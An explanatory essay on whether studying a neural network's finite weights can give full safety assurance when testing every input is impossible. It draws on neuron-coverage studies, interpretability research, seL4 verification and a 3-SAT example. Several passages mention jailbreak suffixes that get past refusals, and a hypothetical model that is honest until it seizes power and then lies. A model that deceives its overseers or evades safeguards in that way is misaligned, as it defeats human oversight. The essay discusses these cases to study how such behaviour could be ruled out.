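# Whether a neural network's finite weights can be fully checked when its inputs cannot

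## What it means to cover a network's inputs or its weights

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior comes from a long list of numbers set by training, called parameters or weights. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of which numbers multiply which, the weights determine what the network computes for every possible input. Neural networks write text, classify images and steer vehicles, and anyone who plans to rely on one needs to know how it behaves. People usually test a network by running it on many inputs and looking at the results, but nobody can run it on every possible input. The list of weights is finite and stored on a disk, and some researchers have concluded that studying it could give the complete coverage that testing cannot. Others doubt this, either because they think people can learn little from the weights without running the network or because they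 think a large network contains too many mechanisms to go through.

### From text to output

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. If a neuron uses that function and has weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the output is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so the output is 0. The weights stayed the same, but the activation changed. An activation is an intermediate value that the network computes while processing one input. Neurons are arranged in layers, each layer feeds the next, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass.

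In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Chris Olah (2022) compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, its architecture to the machine that executes the program, and its activations to the machine's memory during the run. On this view, a single parameter sets how strongly one activation affects a later one, so nobody can interpret it without knowing what both activations represent.

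Language models need a few more steps. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes them for the transformer, the standard architecture. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second layer, made of ordinary neurons, transforms the result. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. After the last block, a calculation turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

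That is one forward pass, and it yields one token. As *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again, so each new token depends on the ones before it. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. The weights therefore fix the probabilities of replies, but the particular reply also depends on the random draws.

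### Counting prompts and counting parameters

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and receives a prompt of exactly 1,000 tokens, a page or two of English. Each position allows 50,000 choices, so there are 50,000^1,000 possible prompts, or about 10^4,699. A tester who ran a billion prompts a second for a billion years would get through roughly 3 × 10^25 of them, a negligible fraction of the total.

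Suppose the same model has 100 billion parameters and stores each in 16 bits, or two bytes. Together they take up 200 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

The two figures measure different things, however. The 10^4,699 figure counts possible prompts, each only about two kilobytes long, while the 1.6 trillion bits are the length of a single network's description. Those bits could be set in vastly more ways than there are prompts, but the network under study has only one setting, so nobody has to examine the others. This asymmetry leads Olah to treat the parameters as a finite description that people might come to understand.

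Nearly all of those 10^4,699 prompts are gibberish that no one would ever type, but even the realistic ones are too many to check. If ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 10^1,000 realistic prompts; if only two could, there would be about 10^301. These branching figures are suppositions, but no believable choice brings the total within reach of testing. Olah, who says he was once invested in checking only realistic inputs, makes the same point about pictures. An arbitrary object could enter almost any photograph from any side, and the result would still be a natural photograph. Realistic inputs are a small fraction of the possible ones, but they still vary along a great many dimensions.

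Besides, attackers do not limit themselves to realistic inputs. For their attack queries, Zhou and colleagues took harmful requests and added suffixes meant to get past the model's refusal.

### Two kinds of coverage

Input coverage is the share of possible inputs on which someone has checked a network's behavior. For long prompts, it is practically zero whatever the tester does. Testers rely on sampling, which means they run the network on randomly drawn inputs and generalize from the results.

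Mechanistic coverage is the share of a network's internal computation that researchers have explained well enough to support claims about behavior. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. The part about arbitrary inputs matters most for a safety claim, because an explanation that fits only the inputs already tried adds nothing to the test results. The paper also describes the steps involved. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then check the proposal, which is only a hypothesis until it has been checked.

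Individual neurons are a poor choice of parts to check because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of one that responds to images of both cats and cars. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties that a network represents internally, usually as directions among its activations (particular patterns across many neurons). Olah concedes that a satisfying definition of a feature is hard to find. A "car detector" ought to count and a "car and cat detector" ought not, yet both are functions of the input. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that carries out one identifiable task, such as the connections through which features for wheels and headlights activate a feature for cars. Even the number of parts is uncertain, because networks also seem to represent more features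 than a layer has dimensions, with some interference between them (superposition).

Input coverage can be expressed as a share of a known total, because anyone can calculate the number of possible prompts. Mechanistic coverage has no agreed total. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and whole layers all fail to divide a network into its natural parts. A statement such as "half of this network has an explanation" therefore has no definite meaning unless its author specifies the unit being counted and the standard of explanation.

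### Neuron coverage

Software engineers have tried something simpler, which is to count the neurons that a set of tests activates. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, took the idea from code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. Code coverage is useless for a network, because nearly every input runs through the same code. On most of the systems they examined, a single random input executed 100% of the code and activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Their measure is:

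neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

The tester picks the threshold, and the choice greatly affects the measured coverage. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a six-neuron network where the same activations give a coverage of 4/6 at a threshold of 0 and 1/6 at a threshold of 0.75.

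DeepXplore searched for inputs that would both activate new neurons and make similar networks disagree, and it found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One driving network steered left correctly at a bend, but when the picture was slightly darker it steered to the right, into the guardrail. However, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes such successes more to the deliberate search for failures than to high coverage, arguing that adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that the network errs) lie throughout the space that coverage measures divide up.

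Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They modified two standard attack algorithms to reward activity across more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites for eight image networks. They then checked whether suites with higher coverage contained more successful attacks, as they should if coverage is a good guide to defects. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive link, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. They claim only a lack of correlation, not that the measure is useless, but they warn against using it as a target. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether coverage helps with repair by retraining networks on tests that had raised coverage and on tests that had not. They found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting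 models.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that coverage is different from the power to reveal faults. A test suite made up only of unusual cases may expose many faults but leave most ordinary inputs untried, so failing to predict faults does not by itself make a measure of thoroughness a bad one. However, the measure they study, a 2023 successor to neuron coverage that scores how widely neurons' outputs vary, also does badly at measuring thoroughness. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing yields less coverage. The measure's designers had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, reordering the tests lowered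 it by as much as 10.42%.

The results of Ren and colleagues on language models bear most directly on safety claims. The researchers began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly. In BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, these texts activated 100% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.25 and 99.9% at 0.50. The researchers then altered the texts until the model misclassified them. In one of their illustrations, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" flips a model's judgment of whether two questions mean the same thing. At the lowest threshold, BERT's coverage could not rise because it was already 100%. The original texts had activated every neuron without including any of the failures that a few small edits produced.

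At a threshold of 0.75, coverage still had some room to rise, and the error-causing texts raised BERT's coverage from 83.0% to between 85.2% and 86.4%. Harmless alterations raised it nearly as much. Across all the measures and model types, the error-causing texts added only about 0.3 of a percentage point more than harmless ones did (the paper gives both 0.28 and 0.32). Coverage was a better guide to the variety of the test inputs, tracking how widely they were spread in 26 of 33 configurations. Activations do carry information, since Zhou and colleagues found clear differences in coverage between ordinary queries and attacks, but high total coverage does not show that a network is safe.

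An example from Pei and colleagues helps to explain why. In it, a network has one neuron for noses and another for red things. A photograph of a face activates the first and a photograph of a red car activates the second, so neuron coverage is complete before anyone tests the two together. A photograph of a clown activates both, and the network may well classify the clown as a car. One could count combinations of neurons instead, but Ren and colleagues left out the measures that do so because the computation required grows exponentially. Even the most detailed count of activations doesn't record how a neuron's activity affects the output, which an explanation would have to supply.

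### Presence, frequency and universal questions

How much coverage is enough depends on what one wants to know. Pei and colleagues describe a program that misbehaves only on the input 0xdeadbeef. If its inputs are 32-bit numbers, there are about 4.3 billion of them, so a random test will almost certainly miss the bad one. A programmer who reads the source code, however, may spot the faulty line in a minute. A language model could have a similar flaw, giving sound medical advice except after one rare phrase, when its advice is harmful. People could ask at least three different questions about such a model.

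A presence question is about whether a network contains a mechanism of a given kind, such as one that responds to the phrase by switching the advice. To show that it does, researchers would locate the mechanism, disable it, and see the harmful advice stop while the network's other behavior stays the same. A user who happens to enter the phrase and gets the harmful advice has also shown that something in the weights produces it, though not what. Showing that no such mechanism exists is far harder, because researchers would have to explain so much of the network that the unexplained part could not contain one. Without a total for mechanistic coverage, they would have trouble judging whether they had explained enough.

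A frequency question is about how often a behavior occurs over a stated distribution of inputs, such as how many of a million questions from ordinary patients get harmful answers. Sampling works well for this and requires no understanding of the weights. If n random draws produce no failure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a million clean answers put it below three in a million. The bound holds only for that distribution. Suppose the phrase that triggers harmful answers appears in one question in a billion. A million draws will miss it 999 times out of 1,000, and the bound will still be correct. But at a billion questions a day, the model would give about one harmful answer daily, and anyone who knew the phrase could get one on demand. The alternative to sampling is a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of average behavior deduced from the structure of the weights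 without assuming that unseen inputs resemble tested ones.

A universal question asks whether any permitted input produces the behavior, such as whether any prompt, however odd, draws harmful advice from this model. One example is enough to show that the answer is yes. To show that the answer is no, the tester of the 32-bit program can run every input, which takes about 72 minutes at a million inputs a second. Running all 10^4,699 prompts is impossible, and finding no harmful advice in a sample of any feasible size does not show that no prompt produces it. The remaining option is a proof from the weights that holds for every permitted prompt, much as a mathematician proves something about all even numbers without listing them.

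Answering the presence question does not establish whether the model will give harmful advice on any permitted prompt. A filter in front of the model may block the phrase, so no permitted prompt triggers the mechanism even though it exists. Or the model may contain no mechanism for harmful advice and still give it on a prompt where several harmless mechanisms combine, as the nose and the color did in the clown's photograph.

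## The case that finite weights can be covered

Olah's 2022 note gives the basic argument for studying weights instead of inputs. It begins with the curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible inputs multiplies with each added dimension. Researchers usually treat this as a puzzle about learning, because a network trains on only a tiny share of the inputs it may later receive. Olah points out that it is just as much a puzzle for people trying to understand the trained network, who don't have time to go through all the inputs either.

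A single neuron shows how the weights might help. Suppose it has 300 inputs, each either 0 or 1. It then has 300 weights and 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible combinations of inputs. One more input would double the number of combinations but add only one weight. An engineer who needs to know whether the neuron's weighted sum can ever exceed 50 can't try every combination, but she can add up the positive weights with fewer than 300 additions. Their total is the largest possible sum, reached when every input with a positive weight is 1 and all the others are 0. If the total is 42, no combination of inputs takes the sum past 50.

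Olah compares the task to reverse engineering software, where programmers work out what a compiled program does without having its source code. The program can have as many possible inputs as a network, but programmers often succeed because, he argues, the length of the code does not grow exponentially with the size of the input. A program that searches a document for the word "refund" may take ten lines whether the document has ten pages or ten thousand, and a reader can see from those lines what it will do with any document. He hopes people can learn to read a network's parameters in the same way.

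Olah mentions two other ways to avoid the curse of dimensionality. Researchers can study toy networks with so few inputs that they are easy to understand fully, or study how a large network behaves close to one particular input, as with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. Neither method covers a large network's behavior on all its inputs, so neither can show that the network will never do a particular thing.

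### Size and variables

The largest language models of 2022 had hundreds of billions of parameters, so their weights, though finite, may be too numerous to manage. Olah replies that a compiled operating system is also very large, and people can often understand one eventually. He doesn't expect a short explanation or a standard procedure. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he guesses that any interesting real network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, would be for someone who knew nothing about it. He suggests that researchers understand small portions rigorously and work outwards.

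Even an understood network would have a long explanation. Olah gives the example of a car detector in an image network, which responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. He thinks a list of the detector's connections is the simplest account of it, once people know what each one connects.

This argument holds only if researchers can also understand the network's activations, which are like the variables in a line of code. A reader cannot understand y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. The curse of dimensionality applies to activations too. A layer of 300 neurons that are each either on or off has 2^300 possible patterns, too many for anyone to learn what they mean by going through them. A programmer faces the same problem with a computer's memory and solves it by dividing the memory into variables that each make sense separately. Olah concludes that researchers must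 likewise split activations into pieces they can understand independently. He considers this more basic than modularity, the division of a program into separate routines. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to follow, but he finds the thought of a program without coherent variables "terrifying".

If the split succeeds, each weight can be read by itself as a connection between two known features. Programmers have an advantage, however, because even a compiled program without its variable names comes from code that people organized so that others could work on it. Training produces weights directly from an objective, and Olah observes in the talk that nothing like source code exists in between.

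### What the number of bits guarantees

A parameter stored in b bits has 2^b possible values, so P parameters have (2^b)^P = 2^(Pb) possible settings. A given architecture therefore allows at most 2^(Pb) different networks, and Pb bits are enough to specify one. For the model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters, that is 1.6 trillion bits. The number of networks that behave differently is lower, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, changes the file but not the behavior.

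A table could record, for each of the 10^4,699 prompts of 1,000 tokens, whether the model is more likely than not to give harmful advice. Each entry is a yes or a no, so there are 2^(10^4,699) ways to fill in the table. At most 2^(1.6 trillion) of them can belong to a model of this size and design. Such a model therefore cannot produce nearly all of the possible tables, including nearly all of those in which each prompt gets its own unrelated answer. This supports Olah's case, because the model must handle vast numbers of prompts by shared rules, which gives researchers something general to look for, though the rules may not be simple.

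But the bound limits only the length of the description, and working out what follows from a description can still be hard. The weight file already meets the bound, and a person can have the file without understanding anything about the network. Even people who understand a description perfectly may be unable to answer a simple question about it. For example, a program of about ten lines can take an even number greater than 2, look for two prime numbers that add up to it, and print "no" if there are none. Any programmer can follow it, but whether some input makes it print "no" is the question behind Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. Restricting the program to numbers of at most 1,000 digits makes its inputs finite, like a network's, but there are still far too many to run. Knowing the number of bits in a network is not enough to tell whether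 questions about it will be as easy as the one about the single neuron or as hard as this one. Theorists have proved that for some kinds of network, such questions are hard in the worst case.

### Listing every feature

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned Olah's argument into a safety aim. The group, which included Olah, wanted to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but knew of no way to show this. They proposed identifying and listing all of a model's features. Researchers could then make statements that begin "no feature in this network", which would be a large step towards saying that certain types of circuit do not exist. They also hoped that a complete list would help them catch problems nobody had thought to test for.

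They add in a footnote that showing a model has no "deceptive behavior" feature is not quite what they want. A model that can summarize a novel about a swindler presumably has to represent deception, so researchers should expect to find such a feature in any capable model. A more useful claim would be that none of the features for deceptive behavior takes part in circuits X, Y and Z, which might be the ones that determine the model's reports to users about its own work.

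Both versions answer a presence question, so they leave open whether harmless parts could still combine to produce deceptive text. The toy models in the same paper suggest one way parts can interfere with each other. These are small networks trained to compress a set of features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. When each feature was rarely active, the networks used superposition, for instance storing five features as overlapping directions in two dimensions. Without superposition, the weights that recover the first feature are (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), so only that feature affects the result. With superposition, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, ...), where ε is a small number, so every other feature also affects the result slightly.

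Suppose ε is 0.01 and a feature's activity ranges from 0 to 1. An ordinary input that activates five other features shifts the result by at most 0.05. An input designed to activate 200 features with positive stray weights could shift it by 2, twice as much as the first feature contributes at full strength. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. They hesitate to say how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks. Although the researchers already knew every feature in the toy networks, an attacker could still exploit the interference between features.

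In his talk, Olah says the ultimate aim is to establish that a model will never deliberately do X in any situation it could be in. His best guess at how to do this is to show that the model has no features that take part in deliberately doing X. The word "deliberately" makes this claim narrower than the universal question about behavior. A model that gave dangerous advice because of stray interference would not violate it, though its user would be no better off. Olah calls the aim "ambitious and wild" and says researchers are nowhere near it. He worries most about superposition, because a feature that activates very rarely could lie in a direction nobody has examined. He is more optimistic about scale, since AI systems might automate much of the work and recurring patterns might simplify it.

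Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people can find jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) only by trying them. He suggests that looking inside a model might make it possible to block all of them systematically, which would answer a question about every possible input. He reports a more modest goal for Anthropic, which is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also thinks that the 30 million features found in one model are only a small fraction of its total. A method that detects most problems could be very valuable, but it would not show that a model will never misbehave.

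### A network that unfolds into tables

For one kind of network, researchers have come close to what Olah describes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers without multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, the layers of ordinary neurons. The remaining network is mostly linear, meaning the combined effect of two contributions is the sum of their separate effects. Researchers can therefore multiply weight matrices until the result is expressed only in terms of tokens, whose meaning people already know, with no intermediate variables to interpret.

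The simplest case has no attention layers either. The model looks up a vector for the present token and converts it into a score for every possible next token. If W_E is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and W_U is the matrix that turns vectors into scores, the product W_U W_E is a table with an entry for each pair of present and next tokens. The entry for "Barack" followed by "Obama" would be high. An attention layer adds two more tables for each of its heads:

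attention table = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E

output table = W_U W_OV W_E

Here W_QK and W_OV are products of the head's weights. The attention table shows how strongly the head attends from a given current token to a given earlier token. The output table shows how much attending to that earlier token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion entries. A one-layer model with 12 heads has 25 such tables, including the direct one, for a total of 62.5 billion entries. If its vectors are 768 numbers long and its heads 64 wide, the model has about 79 million parameters, so the readable version is nearly 800 times as long as the original. A person reading one entry a second would need almost 2,000 years to finish. But a computer can search the tables, and the largest entries were informative. By one measure, 10 of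 the 12 heads in one model mainly copied earlier tokens.

The tables also explained some odd mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". This is because one table shows which words make the head attend to "keep", the other shows which words become more likely when it does, and neither covers combinations of all three words. A reader of the tables can predict these errors before seeing text that triggers them.

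One can even prove claims about every possible prompt. Each head's attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, so its effect on a token's score is an average of entries in that token's column of the output table. To show that a harmful token never outranks a certain harmless one, a computer subtracts the harmless token's entry from the harmful token's in every row of the direct table and the 12 output tables. This takes 13 × 50,000 = 650,000 subtractions. If the differences are at most 1 in the direct table and at most −0.5 in each output table, the harmful token finishes at least 5 points behind on every prompt. With other numbers, the check might be inconclusive. If the differences in each output table were as high as 2, the upper bound on the harmful token's lead would be 25 points, but there might be no prompt that makes all the heads reach their maximum at once.

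All this applies to a simplified model, because Elhage and colleagues leave out a rescaling step called layer normalization. They are also cautious about saying that anyone fully understands such a network. They compare understanding it to looking at a large database and knowing what it means to query it. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

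A second attention layer can use the output of the first, and in small models this gives rise to induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. The researchers tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, which are unlike ordinary text, and the heads behaved as predicted. An explanation based on the mechanism therefore held for inputs far from the training data. But heads in different layers can also combine into "virtual" heads, each with its own tables. A model with 96 layers, as in OpenAI's GPT-3, and only 12 heads per layer would have 656,640 possible combinations of two heads and about 247 million of three. Such combinations mattered little in the two-layer model that was analyzed, but the researchers suspect they matter more in larger models.

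Restoring the MLP layers causes a more serious problem. Take a neuron that adds up two signals, each 0 or 1, subtracts 1, and turns negative results into 0. Either signal alone produces 0, while both together produce 1. A table that lists each signal's effect separately contains two zeros and wrongly predicts 0 for the pair. A correct table would need an entry for every combination of signals, which brings back the exponential growth that the earlier tables avoided. Three tokens alone have 50,000^3, or 1.25 × 10^14, ordered combinations. Researchers can't leave the MLP layers out either, because these hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and many attention heads interact with them. Elhage and colleagues expect that following such a network without listing combinations will require neurons that people can interpret individually, and they had found few.

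### What happened when people tried to cover software

The most favorable case for Olah's comparison with operating systems in the history of software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report that they can predict how the kernel will behave "in every possible situation". They precisely specified what the kernel should do and wrote a computer-checked proof that its C code does exactly that.

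Such a proof uses invariants to cover endless sequences of events. Invariants are statements that are true at the start and that no operation can make false. If a counter starts at 0 and every operation either adds 2 or leaves it alone, the counter is always even, whatever the order and number of operations. The prover checks each operation once, without listing the sequences. In the larger of the two stages of the seL4 proof, establishing invariants took 80% of the effort, according to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014).

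The seL4 proof took a lot of work. *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and is 200,000 lines long. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line covered. Klein and colleagues estimate that building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5, though 9 of those went into general tools and methods. They expect a similar proof for a new kernel to take about 6 person-years.

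Larger systems are even harder to verify. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites a study of seL4 and other large proofs in which the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement being proved. On that pattern, a statement ten times as long needs a proof a hundred times as long. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which presents an operating system built on seL4, says that verification like seL4's takes too much effort for most systems, especially complete operating systems. Its design consists of small modules that have simple specifications and can be verified independently. Under the square rule, ten modules with specifications a tenth as long as the undivided system's would take a tenth of the total effort to verify.

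Tests and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof work on it began in earnest, and the proof then revealed another 144. These counts are not a fair comparison of testing and proof, because nobody had set out to test the kernel exhaustively. Many of the defects were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the hardware used the value 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was active, and most of the code checked for it correctly, but one line checked for a different value. Klein and colleagues conclude that ordinary testing may miss more simple, obvious faults than people expect.

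The seL4 team also had advantages that people studying neural networks lack. They designed the kernel with proof in mind and could rewrite code that made the proof awkward. They made 54 changes to the C code for this reason. They also had a specification, whereas nobody has written a specification that a computer could check for "harmful advice". Even so, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, their proof assumes that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level ARM code are correct, and that some 1,200 lines of startup code have put the kernel into a proper initial state. A proof about a network would likewise cover only the network as the proof describes it, not the software around it.

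Updates add to the work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* reports that re-verification took about a person-year after the team changed how the kernel handles replies between programs. Further training can change any or all of a network's weights at once, so researchers might have to repeat much of their analysis after every update.

The Heartbleed flaw is a less encouraging case. It was introduced in a March 2012 release of OpenSSL, an encryption library that a large share of the world's web servers used, and the public learned of it in April 2014. The faulty code handled a routine exchange in which one computer sends a short message, states its length, and gets the same message back to confirm that the connection is still open. The code did not check the stated length against the actual length. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was 64 kilobytes long, and receive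 up to 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include passwords or private keys.

The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL could be found by reading the code, which was finite and public, but readers missed it for two years. The code had variable names and comments, which a network's weights lack, yet the line that copied the message looked unremarkable. To see the danger, a reader had to ask where the message's length came from and whether anything had checked it. Ordinary traffic didn't expose the flaw because properly working programs state the true length. An attempt to prove that the program never reads past the end of a message would have failed at that line until someone added the check, but nobody had tried.

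Olah is right that people can eventually understand an operating system, in the sense that they can explain how it works, repair it and extend it. Programmers also understood OpenSSL in this sense. The seL4 team achieved a much stronger kind of understanding for 7,500 lines of code, and only that kind supports a claim about every input.

### What the argument needs

Weights can give that stronger kind of coverage only if the network splits into parts that people can understand separately. Software has such parts because programmers put them there. Attention-only transformers can partly do without them, because their weights connect tokens to tokens. In other networks researchers have to discover the parts, and when there is superposition they can't do so just by looking at individual neurons.

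The parts must also mean the same thing on every input. If a feature stands for "medical question" on all the texts that researchers have examined, but for something else after a rare phrase, any conclusion that relies on it is undermined. There is some evidence of this problem in single neurons. Elhage and colleagues note that many neurons in language models seem to have one clear meaning judging by their strongest activations, but respond more weakly to other things. They also warn against explanations that work only on a narrow range of inputs, since a safety claim has to hold even for inputs unlike those of training. The seL4 team proved that each invariant always holds. For a feature, researchers usually have only examples, so establishing what it means brings back the problem of covering all inputs, which they had hoped to avoid.

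Finally, it must be computationally feasible to work out what the parts do in combination. The engineer with the single neuron could find its largest possible sum by adding its positive weights. If a second layer adds up the outputs of a hundred such neurons, she can calculate each neuron's maximum in the same way. But the input that drives one neuron to its maximum may hold another at zero, so the sum of the hundred maxima is only an upper limit, which may be far above anything the network can reach. To find the true maximum, she has to consider how the neurons constrain one another.

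## The reply that weights must be run to be understood

An engineer can learn something about 2^300 inputs by adding up a neuron's positive weights, without trying any of the inputs. Some critics doubt that anyone can do the same for a network that does useful work. Their objection has a strong and a weak form, which are easily confused. The strong claim, which is false, is that only running a network reveals how it behaves on an untried input. The weak claim, which is very probably true, is that no general shortcut exists, so a method that works efficiently on some networks will fail or take impossibly long on others.

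### What finite evidence can establish

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, defends a version of the strong claim in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Scientific American, 2025), which draws on his paper in the journal *AI & Society*. He compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to do so until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Everything anyone could observe before that date fits both rules, so Arvan concludes that no research could have established which one the model had learned. That date has passed, but the argument works the same way with any later one.

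He applies the argument to interpretability as well as to testing, because he thinks researchers can only collect evidence from a tiny subset of the situations a model could face. He also considers simulation inadequate, because testers can have a model run simulated critical infrastructure but cannot safely let it run the real thing.

Physicists arguably have the same problem, since gravity could stop working next year, and they sensibly prefer the simpler rule that it will keep working. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the forum LessWrong, accepts this reasoning for nature but not for language models, because their training can have complex effects that nobody intended. That caution is reasonable, since a model trained to do well in tests could learn a rule that holds only in tests.

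Arvan's argument works against someone who sees only a model's outputs, but someone who has the weights is in a different position. If the date is part of the prompt, the two rules call for different answers to some prompts, so a single set of weights cannot follow both. The weights already determine the probabilities of the model's answers to prompts dated 2040, even if no one has run such a prompt, so researchers who have the weights don't need to extrapolate from a sample of the model's behavior. Working out what the weights imply is still difficult, but the difficulty is computational, which is the subject of the weak claim.

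Arvan is right that researchers extrapolate when they infer a feature's meaning from examples of when it activates. He also warns about what a model may learn later, and no analysis of a model's current weights covers its weights after further training. But neither point shows that the current weights can be understood only by running them.

*Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the opposite view to Arvan's. It holds that people can anticipate a system's responses to new inputs if, and only if, they understand how it is organized. Between the two are people who think such understanding is possible in principle but may take too much work. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) attributes to Dan Hendrycks and Roman Yampolskiy the view that a deep understanding of how data shape a network's structure and behavior may be intractable. The paper replies that researchers have already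 found interpretable structure in large language models, but grants that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

### A network in which every neuron has a clear meaning

The logic puzzle 3-SAT (SAT is short for "satisfiability") makes it possible to test these views on a network whose workings are fully known. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause contains three literals, which are variables or their negations, and holds if at least one of them is true. Solving the puzzle means determining whether some setting of the variables makes every clause hold.

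To turn the puzzle into a network, let each input be 1 for true or 0 for false, so that the negation of x is 1 − x. ReLU is the usual name for the neuron's function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves others alone. For each clause, the network computes:

clause value = 1 − ReLU(1 − sum of the three literals)

If all three literals are false, their sum is 0 and the clause value is 1 − 1 = 0. If one or more are true, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number and returns 0, so the clause value is 1. For m clauses, the output is:

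output = ReLU(sum of clause values − (m − 1))

If all m clauses hold, the ReLU's input is m − (m − 1) = 1, so the output is 1. If any clause fails, the input is at most 0 and the output is 0.

For the clauses "a or b or not c" and "not a or b or c", setting a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0 makes the literals add up to 2 in the first clause and 0 in the second. The clause values are then 1 and 0, so the output is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Changing b to 1 raises the sums to 3 and 1, so both clauses hold and the output is ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.

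Now take 100 variables and 420 clauses chosen at random. The network has one hidden neuron for each clause and one output neuron. It has 42,841 parameters, including biases, and only 1,680 of its weights are nonzero. Each hidden neuron activates exactly when its clause fails. There is no superposition, and each neuron's label follows from its weights and is right on every input, so nobody has to guess its meaning from examples. One person could label the whole network by hand in a day or two.

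Suppose an output of 1 stands for harmful advice. To determine whether this network can ever give harmful advice, we have to determine whether any input satisfies all 420 clauses. There are 2^100 inputs, about 1.3 × 10^30, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 40 trillion years. Random sampling doesn't help, because a random input satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8 and all 420 with an average probability of (7/8)^420, or about 4 × 10^−25. A billion random tests will almost certainly all give 0, whether or not some other input gives 1.

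The labels do cover some inputs. If one of the clauses is "a or b or not c", every input with a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1 produces an output of 0, whatever the other 97 variables are. Three weights and the output neuron's rule therefore determine the output for 2^97 inputs, an eighth of the total, without anyone running the network on them. Each of the other 419 clauses also determines the output for an eighth of the inputs. The hard part is determining whether these overlapping eighths together cover every input.

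Programs known as SAT solvers can often do this. A solver tentatively sets one variable, say a = 1, and works out the consequences. Clauses that contain "a" now hold, while clauses that contain "not a" need one of their other two literals to be true. When only one literal in a clause can still be true, the solver has to make it true, which may force the value of another variable and then another. If the forced values contradict each other, no input that begins with those choices can satisfy the formula. A contradiction after 20 choices rules out 2^80 inputs. Modern solvers also record what caused each contradiction so they can avoid repeating it. They settle many formulas of this size in a fraction of a second.

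This refutes the strong claim, because a solver that finds the formula has no solution has proved something about 10^30 inputs after examining a tiny number of partial ones. A defender of the claim could say that the solver is still running the network, with most input values left open. But if that counts as running, a single run can cover 2^80 inputs, and the need to run a network no longer limits what people can learn about it.

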